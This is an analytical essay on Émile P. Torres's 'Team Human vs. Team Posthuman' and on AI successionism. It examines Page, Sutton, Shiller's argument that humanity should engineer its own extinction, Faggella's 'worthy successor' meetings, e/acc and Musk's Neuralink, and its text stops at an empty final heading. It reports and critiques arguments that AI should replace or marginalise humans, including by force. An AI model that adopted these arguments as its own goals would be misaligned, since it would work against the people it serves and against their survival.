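# Émile P. Torres's "Team Human vs. Team Posthuman" and the dispute over AI replacing humanity

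## What the essay argues and where Torres stands

*Team Human vs. Team Posthuman—Which Side Are You On?* is an essay by the American philosopher Émile P. Torres, who uses they/them pronouns. Truthdig, an American news and opinion site, published it on 4 April 2024. Torres argues that many influential people in AI want posthumans to replace *Homo sapiens*, or would not mind if they did. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans make, but differs radically from them. It might be an uploaded mind, a cyborg or a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

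Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" to mean any view that favours the disappearance of our species, including its replacement by posthumans. Torres applies the term both to people who say openly that machines should inherit the Earth and to people who have spent years warning the public about human extinction and would reject the label. Torres credits the name "Team Human" to the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, and has been a guest on his podcast of the same name.

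### Torres and TESCREAL

Torres works on existential risk, human extinction and eschatology (ideas about the end of the world), and has published four books, according to The Nation's *Émile Torres* (2026). They once belonged to the movement they now attack. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) says they were an active member from 2009 to 2019 and at the time held the worldview they describe. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to Team Human's *Émile P. Torres*. Torres therefore knows the literature and the people. Their experience is weaker evidence of what any particular person believes today, since former members remember their own version of the beliefs best.

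Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru while curating a series on eugenics for Truthdig. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to alter their bodies and minds radically, perhaps until they become posthuman. Extropianism and singularitarianism are offshoots of transhumanism, and modern cosmism adds the hope of spreading through the universe. The rationalist and effective altruist communities formed around efforts to reason better and make charity more effective, and both came to worry a lot about AI. Longtermists think that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

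Gebru and Torres argued for treating the seven as one bundle in a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in the same week as the essay. Their thesis, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the ideals behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) go back to Anglo-American eugenics. In the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they also argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but that nobody has defined AGI well enough to test it for safety.

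By November 2026 Torres was describing TESCREAL more broadly, as the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley, and saying that every major company in the race to superintelligence came directly out of the movement. Critics doubt that the term is useful. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. This dispute matters less for the April 2024 essay because Torres never uses the acronym there. They argue about named people and movements, and the argument can be judged on those claims.

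### The argument

Torres begins with public fear of human extinction. In a 2017 survey, about 40% of Americans put the odds that global warming would drive humans extinct at 50% or higher, and in a 2023 survey, 55% were somewhat or very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Torres says most people would call human extinction bad, but the essay is about those who would not.

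Some people want humanity to go extinct without a successor. Philosophical pessimists think human life contains so much suffering that it would be better if no humans existed. Some radical environmentalists think only our extinction can save the rest of nature.

Other pro-extinctionists want a successor to replace humanity. Torres cites Google's co-founder Larry Page, the computer scientists Hans Moravec, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the philosopher Derek Shiller, along with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Torres considers this kind of pro-extinctionism more dangerous, partly because its adherents have money and laboratories, and partly because the accelerationist view, as Torres reads it, is compatible with machines taking over by force. Most pessimists and environmentalists insist that humanity should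 die out voluntarily.

Transhumanists and longtermists, such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, say that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. Torres replies that they count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity". By that definition, every member of *Homo sapiens* could die without "human extinction" occurring, as long as suitable posthumans still existed. So a transhumanist and an ordinary reader can both say "we must prevent human extinction" and want quite different futures. Torres also puts Elon Musk in this group, although Musk calls himself a humanist.

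None of this yet shows that transhumanists and longtermists want our species to end. Torres describes them as "mostly indifferent", with some in favour. Torres places even the indifferent on the other team because of a prediction that posthumans, once they run the world, will push ordinary humans to the margins or, more likely, eliminate them, since there would be no reason to keep an inferior model. Torres gives this prediction only a few sentences, but the argument needs it to show that these people are working towards the loss of *Homo sapiens*, whether they admit it or not. Otherwise, Torres has shown only that they would tolerate that loss under some conditions.

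The essay describes more positions than the two teams in its title. "Team Human" consists of people who want *Homo sapiens* to keep its place. "Team Posthuman" includes both those who want a successor species and those who would be content with one. Pessimists who want an empty Earth belong to neither team, because they don't want posthumans either.

In the essay, Torres defines the members of Team Human, the real "humanists", as people who object to posthumans of any kind "replacing or marginalizing our species within the next few centuries or millennia". The time limit is a large concession, because it leaves a humanist free to accept, or even welcome, posthuman successors in fifty thousand years. Torres accepts elsewhere in the essay that our species will disappear in the very long run. The objection is therefore to replacement soon, and "soon" is loose, since a few centuries and a few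 millennia differ by a factor of ten. A longtermist who expected a slow transition over a hundred thousand years, and opposed anything faster, would count as a member of Team Human. Torres can fairly answer that hardly anyone in the AI industry is talking about a hundred thousand years. Even so, we need to know a person's timetable before assigning them to a team.

The word "marginalizing" also makes the definition stricter. A future in which humans survive comfortably but posthumans make all the decisions would not meet it.

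### Terminal and final extinction

The essay had no separate names for the two things people might mean by "extinction". Torres introduced names for them in June 2025 in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, drawing on their book *Human Extinction*, which distinguishes at least six types. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors.

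Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. If the last biological humans died over two centuries while AIs they had built went on running cities and launching spacecraft, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. If a virus killed everyone next year and we left no successors, it would be both.

The most thorough pessimists want final extinction. On Torres's reading, Page and Shiller want terminal extinction but would regard final extinction as a tragedy. Torres says that longtermists also mean final extinction when they say human extinction must be avoided.

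Torres also added a category, "extinction neutralism," for people who do not care whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. Torres places nearly all TESCREALists somewhere between neutralism and outright pro-extinctionism. This is fairer than dividing everyone into two teams. But Torres then says that neutralism and pro-extinctionism are practically indistinguishable, since posthumans would have no reason to let us use resources they could put to better use.

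That seems too quick. A neutralist would have no reason to object to a treaty that guaranteed biological humans the Earth for as long as they wanted it and left posthumans free to settle everywhere else, but someone who thinks our resources should go to better lives than ours would. The two attitudes are equivalent in practice only if no such arrangement could last.

Torres has since come closer to saying this. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from replacing humanity with it. Those who accept only the first hold a "coexistence view", and those who accept both hold a "replacement view". Torres grants that a person can consistently hold the coexistence view, but calls it totally implausible as a forecast because humans would be useless to posthumans and in their way. That may well be right. People do keep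 some things that are useless to them, such as wolves and ruined abbeys, though Torres's comparison with the white rhino shows how badly that can go. Either way, Torres disagrees with believers in coexistence about what posthumans would do, and a person can be wrong about that without wanting humans to die.

### Torres's own view of extinction

Torres speaks for Team Human but mostly does not think the end of our species would be terrible in itself. In July 2023 Andrew Anthony reported in *The Observer* that Torres did not want to see or promote human extinction, but saw nothing inherently bad in it if it came about without violence, for instance through falling birth rates.

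Torres's 2025 academic work supplies the theory behind this. Torres starts by separating going extinct from being extinct, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about what else, if anything, matters in judging extinction.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad, because it would rule out future happiness, art and the completion of science. On these views, even a voluntary extinction is a disaster. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime imaginable. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing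 to exist, although most of their defenders still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. All the mainstream views hold that the situation gets worse with each death, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. An equivalence theorist thinks the badness stops rising at that point, while a pro-extinctionist thinks things begin to improve. A further-loss theorist thinks the badness jumps, possibly by an enormous amount, since some longtermists estimate that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people, far more than the eight billion killed in the catastrophe.

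Torres describes themself as an equivalence theorist, with qualifications. They reject pro-extinctionism but have some sympathy with the arguments for it, and think suffering counts for more than happiness. They also have some sympathy with further-loss views, including one they call "humanism". On balance, they think equivalence views are closest to correct.

This view fits very well with speaking for Team Human against an imposed replacement. If a superintelligence killed eight billion people, or if a company built one knowing that it probably would, an equivalence theorist could condemn that as strongly as anybody, without appealing to the value of the species. Torres adds that dying out in a catastrophe would involve a special despair, because nobody could take comfort in knowing that others would carry on. An equivalence theorist could also condemn marginalisation, since it would harm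 living people. So one can accept a world where everyone chooses to be childless and still oppose one where machines push everyone aside. The essay itself treats consent as a big difference between the pessimists and the accelerationists.

Voluntary replacement poses a problem for Torres's position. Suppose that over the next three hundred years everyone freely decides either to upload their mind or to have no children, and by the end only posthumans are left. Nobody has suffered or died early, assuming that uploading is not itself a kind of death. An equivalence theorist should find nothing wrong with this. Yet under the essay's definition a humanist must oppose it, because the definition rules out *any* posthuman replacement within the time limit, even with consent. The June 2025 Truthdig article goes further, urging readers to oppose pro-extinctionism "in all its forms" and saying that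 our species should survive and flourish. An equivalence view cannot support that "should" in the voluntary case, so the support has to come from the further-loss humanism that Torres finds attractive but ranks second.

Torres could close the gap by arguing that voluntary replacement is a fantasy, since some of eight billion people would surely refuse, and a posthuman civilisation that arrived within decades would be imposed on them. This argument is plausible and probably covers every scenario the essay was written to oppose. But it makes opposition to replacement a practical rule, based on a judgement about how replacement would happen. The language of teams suggests a loyalty to the species that is not part of Torres's theory.

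A further difficulty is that Torres gives pessimists credit for wanting extinction to be voluntary, but not transhumanists, many of whom want enhancement to be an individual choice. The best defence of this unequal treatment is that a couple who choose not to have children leave their neighbours much as they were, while people who choose to become vastly more powerful than their neighbours may not. How much worse off the neighbours would be depends, again, on what posthumans would do with the humans who declined to join them.

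## Thinkers who say AI should succeed humanity

Torres's clearest cases are people who welcome machines taking over from humans. Their view is usually called AI successionism, and it holds that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over even if humans die out. Torres dislikes the term because it leaves out people who reject an AI takeover but would be happy for transformed humans to replace the rest of us.

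A person can predict that AI will replace us, accept that prospect without regret, or recommend that we bring it about. Many AI safety researchers think replacement is a real possibility and spend their careers trying to prevent it. In Truthdig, Torres presents Larry Page, Hans Moravec, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber as promoters of much the same view. However, the quotations express different positions, and the best-known words attributed to Page are someone else's.

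### Larry Page and "speciesism"

According to Torres, Page has argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if we let digital minds be free. The wording comes from the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* recounts an argument between Page and Elon Musk. The 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* correctly presents the passage as Tegmark's description of a stance he called "digital utopianism". Torres attributes that label to "one commentator", but doesn't say that the same person wrote the sentence.

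The quarrel is better documented than its exact wording. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Business Insider's account, which places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. In that account, Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Garrison Lovely goes further in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), drawing on press reports from 2023. He writes that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

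It is fairly safe to conclude that Page favoured digital successors and thought resistance to them was a prejudice. It is less clear whether he would mind if humans died out, since someone could hold every view in Tegmark's summary and still expect humans to benefit. The claim that biological life in Page's utopia has been "marginalized and perhaps even eliminated entirely" is Torres's interpretation. These accounts are other people's versions of what Page said in private more than a decade ago, so a careful writer would say that he "reportedly" held the view.

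### Moravec, Schmidhuber and Sutton

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, clearly fits Torres's description. In the 1989 article that Torres quotes, he describes himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and then suggests ways to speed this up. He is cheerful because he does not see the replacement of humans by machines as a loss. In a remark that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec calls the machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". He welcomes terminal extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*, but not final extinction, which would leave no successors.

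Schmidhuber, another well-known AI researcher, is a weaker example. He says that in the long run "humans will not remain the crown of creation", and that this is okay because there is beauty in being a tiny part of a grander scheme leading the universe towards complexity. He predicts and accepts this change but does not recommend anything. He also does not say that humans will die out, and they could survive without being the crown of creation. Nor does he say how long the long run is. Torres only asks humanists to oppose replacement in the next few millennia, so this quotation alone does not show that Schmidhuber belongs on Team Posthuman.

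Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial, error and reward. Torres quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. These quotations also appear in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of AI dangers from which Torres borrows a definition of accelerationism. Torres also attributes to Sutton a description of a world run by AIs as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". In the survey, that phrase comes from a different source and describes the achievement of developing superintelligence. The misattribution makes Sutton sound more enthusiastic about our disappearance than he was, though the other quotations support Torres's point without it.

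Torres leaves out what Sutton hopes will happen. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes a 2023 conference session in which Sutton argued that people and AIs with different goals could live together peacefully, much as people already do. He thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He did not want every system to be free, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception.

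Sutton would like coexistence, but he doesn't seem to think much would be lost without it. In a 2015 talk he imagined that everything fails and AI kills us all, and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He later told Lovely, for Jacobin, that "biological extinction, that's not the point", because the light of our understanding "can go on without meat humans". This closely matches the view Torres now calls extinction neutralism. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Lovely that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this should be a crime.

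In September 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument for the inevitability of succession:

1. No government or organisation can give humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

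Sutton said the result will be succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans. The fourth step is doubtful as a rule about people, since the most intelligent citizens don't run most countries. But Sutton only needs it to hold for a gap in intelligence like the one between humans and chimpanzees, and Torres makes the same comparison to argue that superintelligent machines would take control. The two largely agree on the forecast. A critic who wants to avoid succession should challenge the first step, because governments could agree not to build one kind of machine without agreeing on how to run the world.

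Even if all four steps hold, they give us no reason to welcome succession. Sutton argues separately that, from the point of view of the universe, we are passing from an age of things that replicate to an age of things that are designed, and that we should be proud of it. He thinks it is up to us whether we see the AIs as our offspring or are horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship gives us little reason to approve of our successors, since the Nazis were human too and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton then said that we should want change to be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this "a very important point". The point is important, but it is hard to reconcile with step one. If nobody can decide on humanity's behalf, then nobody can consent on its behalf either, and Sutton has already told people who would refuse that succession is coming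 anyway.

In *The future of AI*, a February talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again called AI the universe's inevitable next big step and said we should embrace it with courage and pride. He has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### The "Worthy Successor" meetings

Since Torres wrote the essay, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has become an organiser for successionism. He argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. In June 2025 he held a gathering on the "posthuman transition" in a $30 million San Francisco mansion. WIRED first reported the event, and Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, repeats Faggella's boast that the guests included founders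 of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion.

A second meeting followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a torch that humanity carries, and said that something else might carry it further and feel kinds of bliss we cannot imagine, in which case we should let it. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that humans should merge with AI and that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and our spirit would in some sense live on.

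Faggella recommends succession only if the successor is worthy. In a post that Kulveit quotes, he writes that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as an example of a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but notes that his position still leaves room for digital species to replace humanity.

Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" is less conditional. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls it the best account of the impulse to welcome our own demise. Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are an intermediary step, a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. On Teslo's reading, Davis has made extinction our species' purpose. But someone has to set a purpose of this kind. Evolution produced creatures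 who can mine silicon and write operas, but it didn't intend either.

### Derek Shiller's argument for engineered extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller doesn't rely on destiny. In his paper "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", he argues from fairly ordinary premises that we "should engineer our extinction". Set out in full, with the steps that he needs but that are easy to pass over, the argument goes like this:

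1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. In the not-too-distant future, we will probably be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
3. We could therefore give them better lives than human lives.
4. The planet's resources are limited, so what humans use is not available for them.
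5. Humanity could bow out at a comparatively small cost to the people then alive.
6. So we should arrange our extinction and leave the resources to them.

Most people would accept the first premise because they picture their own descendants, but Shiller's "future generations" can include anyone who lives later, human or not.

An imaginary island that can support exactly 100 inhabitants, human or artificial, shows how the argument works. A human life there contains 50 units of wellbeing and an artificial life contains 80. A human generation therefore totals 5,000 units, an artificial one 8,000, and a half-and-half population 6,500. Replacing a human with an artificial being always adds 30 units, so the argument gives no reason to stop before the last human is gone. If the last human generation has no children, and each person loses 5 units of wellbeing as a result, the total loss is 500 units.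 Every artificial generation after that has 3,000 more units than a human generation would have had.

Given these numbers, anyone who thinks we must bring about the greatest total wellbeing, regardless of whose it is, has to accept that AI should replace humanity. The same is true if they use average wellbeing instead of the total. Other moral assumptions block this conclusion, some more fully than others.

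Some philosophers think an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. On that view, artificial beings and humans who never come to exist miss nothing. Only the last 100 islanders have anything at stake, and they would lose 500 units, so there is no reason to replace them. This answer does not depend on humans being special, and it fits well with Torres's view that extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. But it also makes it hard to explain why we should leave a decent climate to future people when what we do now determines which people will exist.

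Another answer is that humanity's survival has value of its own, but it matters a lot how we count that value. If survival is worth a fixed 10,000 units, the artificial beings' extra wellbeing outweighs it by the fourth generation. A humanist needs a value that grows by more than 3,000 units a generation, or must refuse to trade humanity for any amount of wellbeing.

Appealing to rights rules out fewer kinds of replacement. If one islander wants children and has a right to them, the others may not override that right for the sake of a larger total. That rules out forced replacement, and in a world of eight billion people, any replacement would probably have to be forced. But rights are no objection if all 100 islanders agree.

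The argument also rests on two doubtful factual assumptions. It stipulates that the island is full, but if the artificial beings lived in orbit and needed nothing from the island, the humans would take nothing from them. The figure of 80 also assumes that artificial beings feel something. If that is uncertain, their expected total is 8,000 multiplied by the probability that they do, which is less than the human total of 5,000 when the probability is below 62.5%. Even a single-minded maximiser should then keep the humans, and should probably want a wide margin of safety, because a mistake would leave an island full of machines that feel nothing.

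### Replies to the successionists

Alexander first hopes Page has thought about consciousness. He accepts that it might come with any sufficiently capable information processing, but it might also belong to only a small subset of minds. He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals rather than something like a hive mind. He also asks whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He argues that any AI with a goal will study physics because it is useful. But music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove it.

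Alexander would be basically fine with a future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art we would not understand and remember us fondly. But he doesn't think such successors will appear by default, and he thinks even splendid ones would have no right to take over by force. On Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that if a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens came to kill us and we had a clever way of stopping them, even Page would use it, and hardly anyone would call that speciesism.

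This objection has some force against Page but less against Faggella, who already says that the successor must be worthy. Alexander and Faggella differ mostly on how hard it would be to create a worthy successor and who would judge its worthiness. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* adds a reason for pessimism: if AIs evolve through competition, the process need not be good for them either, so someone who cares about our AI successors has no reason to rush.

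Samuel's answer is more basic. She writes that value does not come from any cosmic vantage point; it is "always value *to someone*", and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to Sutton when he takes the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. It works less well against Shiller, because the artificial islanders' lives would be valuable to the islanders themselves. To resist him, Samuel has to add that we may favour our own kind over strangers who do not exist yet. That is a respectable position, and most parents hold a version of it, but it is what Page was calling speciesism. Samuel does not want to keep the species unchanged, and she thinks humanists need a better account of which changes to embrace.

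Kulveit is more interested in why successionism spreads than in whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict makes them uncomfortable. Believing that they are helping to create a higher form of life removes the discomfort and lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit thinks such ideas will tend to catch on in AI companies whatever their merits, and that being aware of their appeal is a mild protection against it.

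That may be true of the cheerful researcher in New York. It explains Shiller less well, since he is a philosopher with an argument that needs an answer. One reader complained under *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before replying to them, and that somebody could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit does give some direct replies in an appendix. His best is that successionists slide from "some form of succession may one day be desirable" to "the forms we are likely to get are good". The first claim is hard to refute but doesn't support the second. He also points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, which leaves force or trickery as the main ways to bring succession about.

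### How common the view is

Samuel writes that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is the guest list for the New York meeting, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Their attendance shows that influential people are willing to hear the idea, but not how many of them hold it. Samuel also attended, as did the former congressman Brad Carson, who told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, congratulated Carson on his courage in entering "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which, if true, means that the view is rare.

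Teslo, writing in November 2026 after three weeks in San Francisco, had the impression that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position", though she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took over. David Shapiro, a former believer, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that the number of people who voice this view is growing but still small. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks the believers are few, but says they sit in "stations of great influence" (The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*).

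On the other side, *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI, but this is also an impression. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's more precise estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This figure can mislead. Handover means giving AI lasting control over civilisation's direction while humans go on living, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people would accept extinction.

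This evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from people who often hear the topic discussed. Yet most of them think that outright successionists are a small minority, even in San Francisco. For Torres to be right that the ideology is "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley", many more people would have to hold it than Page, Sutton and the guests Faggella has interviewed.

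## Effective accelerationists and Elon Musk

If effective accelerationists would be content for machines to replace us, the view Torres attacks is much more common than its few open advocates suggest. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, have adopted the e/acc label, among others. But accelerationists have said both that they love humans and that their creed isn't centred on humans. Elon Musk's position is just as hard to classify. He considers himself a humanist, yet in October 2026 he described success for a "biological bootloader" in terms that alarmed people who worry about human replacement.

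### What e/acc claims

The physicist Guillaume Verdon announced the movement in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, in a tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. On 10 July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second of whom also uses a pseudonym, published the reasoning behind it as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument starts from physics:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, roughly speaking disorder.
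2. Living things are good at this, and they get better at it by multiplying.
3. Intelligence helps them further, because it finds patterns that lead to more resources.
4. Companies and states are organisms of a kind, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that steers resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
5. Nobody understands such a complex system well enough to control it from the top, so heavy regulation will slow it down and eventually fail.
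6. We should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow and spread to the stars, which will require moving consciousness into non-biological materials.

The sixth step does not follow from the other five. A reader commenting on the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. If the universe favours growth as strongly as Verdon and bayeslord believe, it is also not obvious why growth needs a movement to promote it.

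They also appeal to Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology. In their version, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more, which they take as a reason to welcome variety and competition. But the average rises because the fitter types become a larger share of the population. Suppose 50 humans replace themselves each generation while 50 AIs double in number. After five generations there are still 50 humans but 1,600 AIs, and the human share has fallen from half to 3%. If there is only room for 100 individuals, that share amounts to three humans.

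A lot depends on whether resources can grow as fast as the machines do. Verdon and bayeslord point out that most free energy lies beyond our solar system, but Torres expects the machines to take control here first.

### "We love humans"

Torres quotes accelerationists on both sides of the question in the Truthdig essay. Together with the *Notes*, the statements run as follows:

| Date | Who and where | Statement |
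|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Verdon and bayeslord, in the *Notes* | E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" |
| December 2022 | Verdon, answering a question on X | The consciousness that e/acc wants to preserve need not be human |
| Summer 2023 | Tan, on X | "more tech means more humans, more prosperity, but also more AIs" |
| October 2023 | Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | The "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is" |
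| 2023 | Verdon, on a podcast | It is not clear why humans should be "the final form of living beings" |
| Not dated by Torres | An issue of the e/acc newsletter | E/acc "isn't human-centric" |
| Not dated by Torres | Another issue of the newsletter | "We are humans, and we love humans" |

Torres suggests that the friendly statements "might just be marketing e/acc to the public". The dates give this some support. Tan and Andreessen made their statements in 2023, the year e/acc took off according to a Business Insider article quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*. The movement therefore had more of a reputation to protect than when Verdon wrote the *Notes*. It would help to know which issue of the newsletter came first.

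On the other hand, people hiding their real views don't usually publish them. Verdon made the frank statements in public and was as frank on the 2023 podcast as he had been the year before. Tan and Andreessen made none of these statements, so they had nothing to cover up.

Disagreement among members explains the record better. Verdon and bayeslord write that "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" are post-humanists, which implies that other parts are not. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that the machines all "work for us", and in a passage quoted by SSRC (2026) he looks forward to "becoming fully human" through technology. He is describing tools, whereas Verdon has in mind successors to humanity. People also used the label loosely, and adding it to an X profile did not commit them to Verdon's physics. In a September 2023 post reproduced by Studio Dirt, someone jokes about naming ten "forks" of e/acc.

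The newsletter's two statements are compatible, since a mother can love her children without thinking that only her children matter. But the statements leave open which would take priority if human flourishing and the growth of consciousness conflicted, which is the case Torres cares about.

Verdon's remarks on the podcast can be read as being about the distant future. He said that humans are badly adapted to other planets and that "some other form of life" will take to the stars, which could be true even if humans stay on Earth for another million years. Some supporters do hold a patient version of the view. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* predicts that minds will eventually move to new substrates but calls for humans to expand into space this century.

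It does not work for Verdon's other statements. In the *Notes* he wants to speed up the transfer of consciousness to machines, and in December 2022 he said he was personally working on it. He wants posthumans soon, but he does not say in any of these passages that humans should disappear. "If humanity perishes in the process, so be it" is Torres's summary of e/acc, not a quotation from it. Verdon's position is closest to what Torres now calls extinction neutralism. He also compares people who fear our successors to a species that fears "evolutionary forks from itself", and says that such fear would have prevented humans from evolving. That is true, but it does not make replacement any better for the species replaced, such as the Neanderthals.

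Torres suspects that the talk of loving humans is marketing for a cosmic creed. The technology writer Molly White takes a more cynical view in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, where the creed itself is a thin cover for ordinary business motives. If White is right, some accelerationists may not have thought about what they want for humanity in a thousand years.

Since 2024 Verdon has argued in public mostly about who should control AI. In April 2026 a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* carried a debate between Verdon, now head of the computing company Extropic, and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents the debate as a choice between pushing AI forward as fast as possible and accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Lonsdale, in *Ep 76*, introduces e/acc as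 Verdon's answer to the "degrowth and doomer movements". None of these descriptions mentions replacing humans, but none reports that Verdon has taken back what he wrote in 2022, so he may still believe it even if the movement no longer promotes it.

### Musk and merging with machines

In late 2023 Musk posted that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists". Torres thinks Musk was referring, at least in part, to the debate over how fast to build advanced AI. Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page over digital successors to humanity and plainly saw himself as a humanist.

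Torres replies that Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims to merge human brains with AI, and that this is extinctionism "in an obvious and undeniable sense" because it moves us towards a world that posthumans will dominate. Torres takes the phrases about jump-starting human evolution from a Futurism article and the one about merging brains with AI from Vox, but Musk has said similar things himself. In Dubai in February 2017, he predicted a "closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" and said it was mostly a matter of bandwidth, the speed of the connection between the two. Fortune (2017) reported him as saying that people who did not merge risked becoming useless. He later told an interviewer, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, and added that he was "still pro-humanity".

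Merging with AI is not extinction in any ordinary sense. People with brain implants are still members of *Homo sapiens*, and their children will be born without implants. This would be true even if every adult on Earth had a Neuralink device. The species would end only if people stopped having ordinary babies, or if those who merged displaced those who had not.

Torres's argument depends on that last possibility, and Musk comes close to conceding it, because he recommends merging on the grounds that people who don't merge will fall behind. If they do, anyone who refuses an implant will be marginalised, and Torres's definition of a humanist rules out marginalisation as well as replacement. Musk can answer that AI is coming whatever Neuralink does, so implants would reduce the number of people left behind, and Neuralink shouldn't be blamed for leaving them behind.

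Merging with AI through Neuralink may not save humanity, because a faster connection does not make the human brain any faster. If an AI can think a million times as much as a person, someone who merges with it supplies about a millionth of the thinking, and it's hard to see why the combination would need them. Scott Alexander doubts that we will get as far as merging, and if he is right, Neuralink will not save humanity or replace it. On Astral Codex Ten he asks whether humans and AIs will merge and answers "not by default", and he is more confident of this than of his other answers about AI successors.

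### The "bootloader" post

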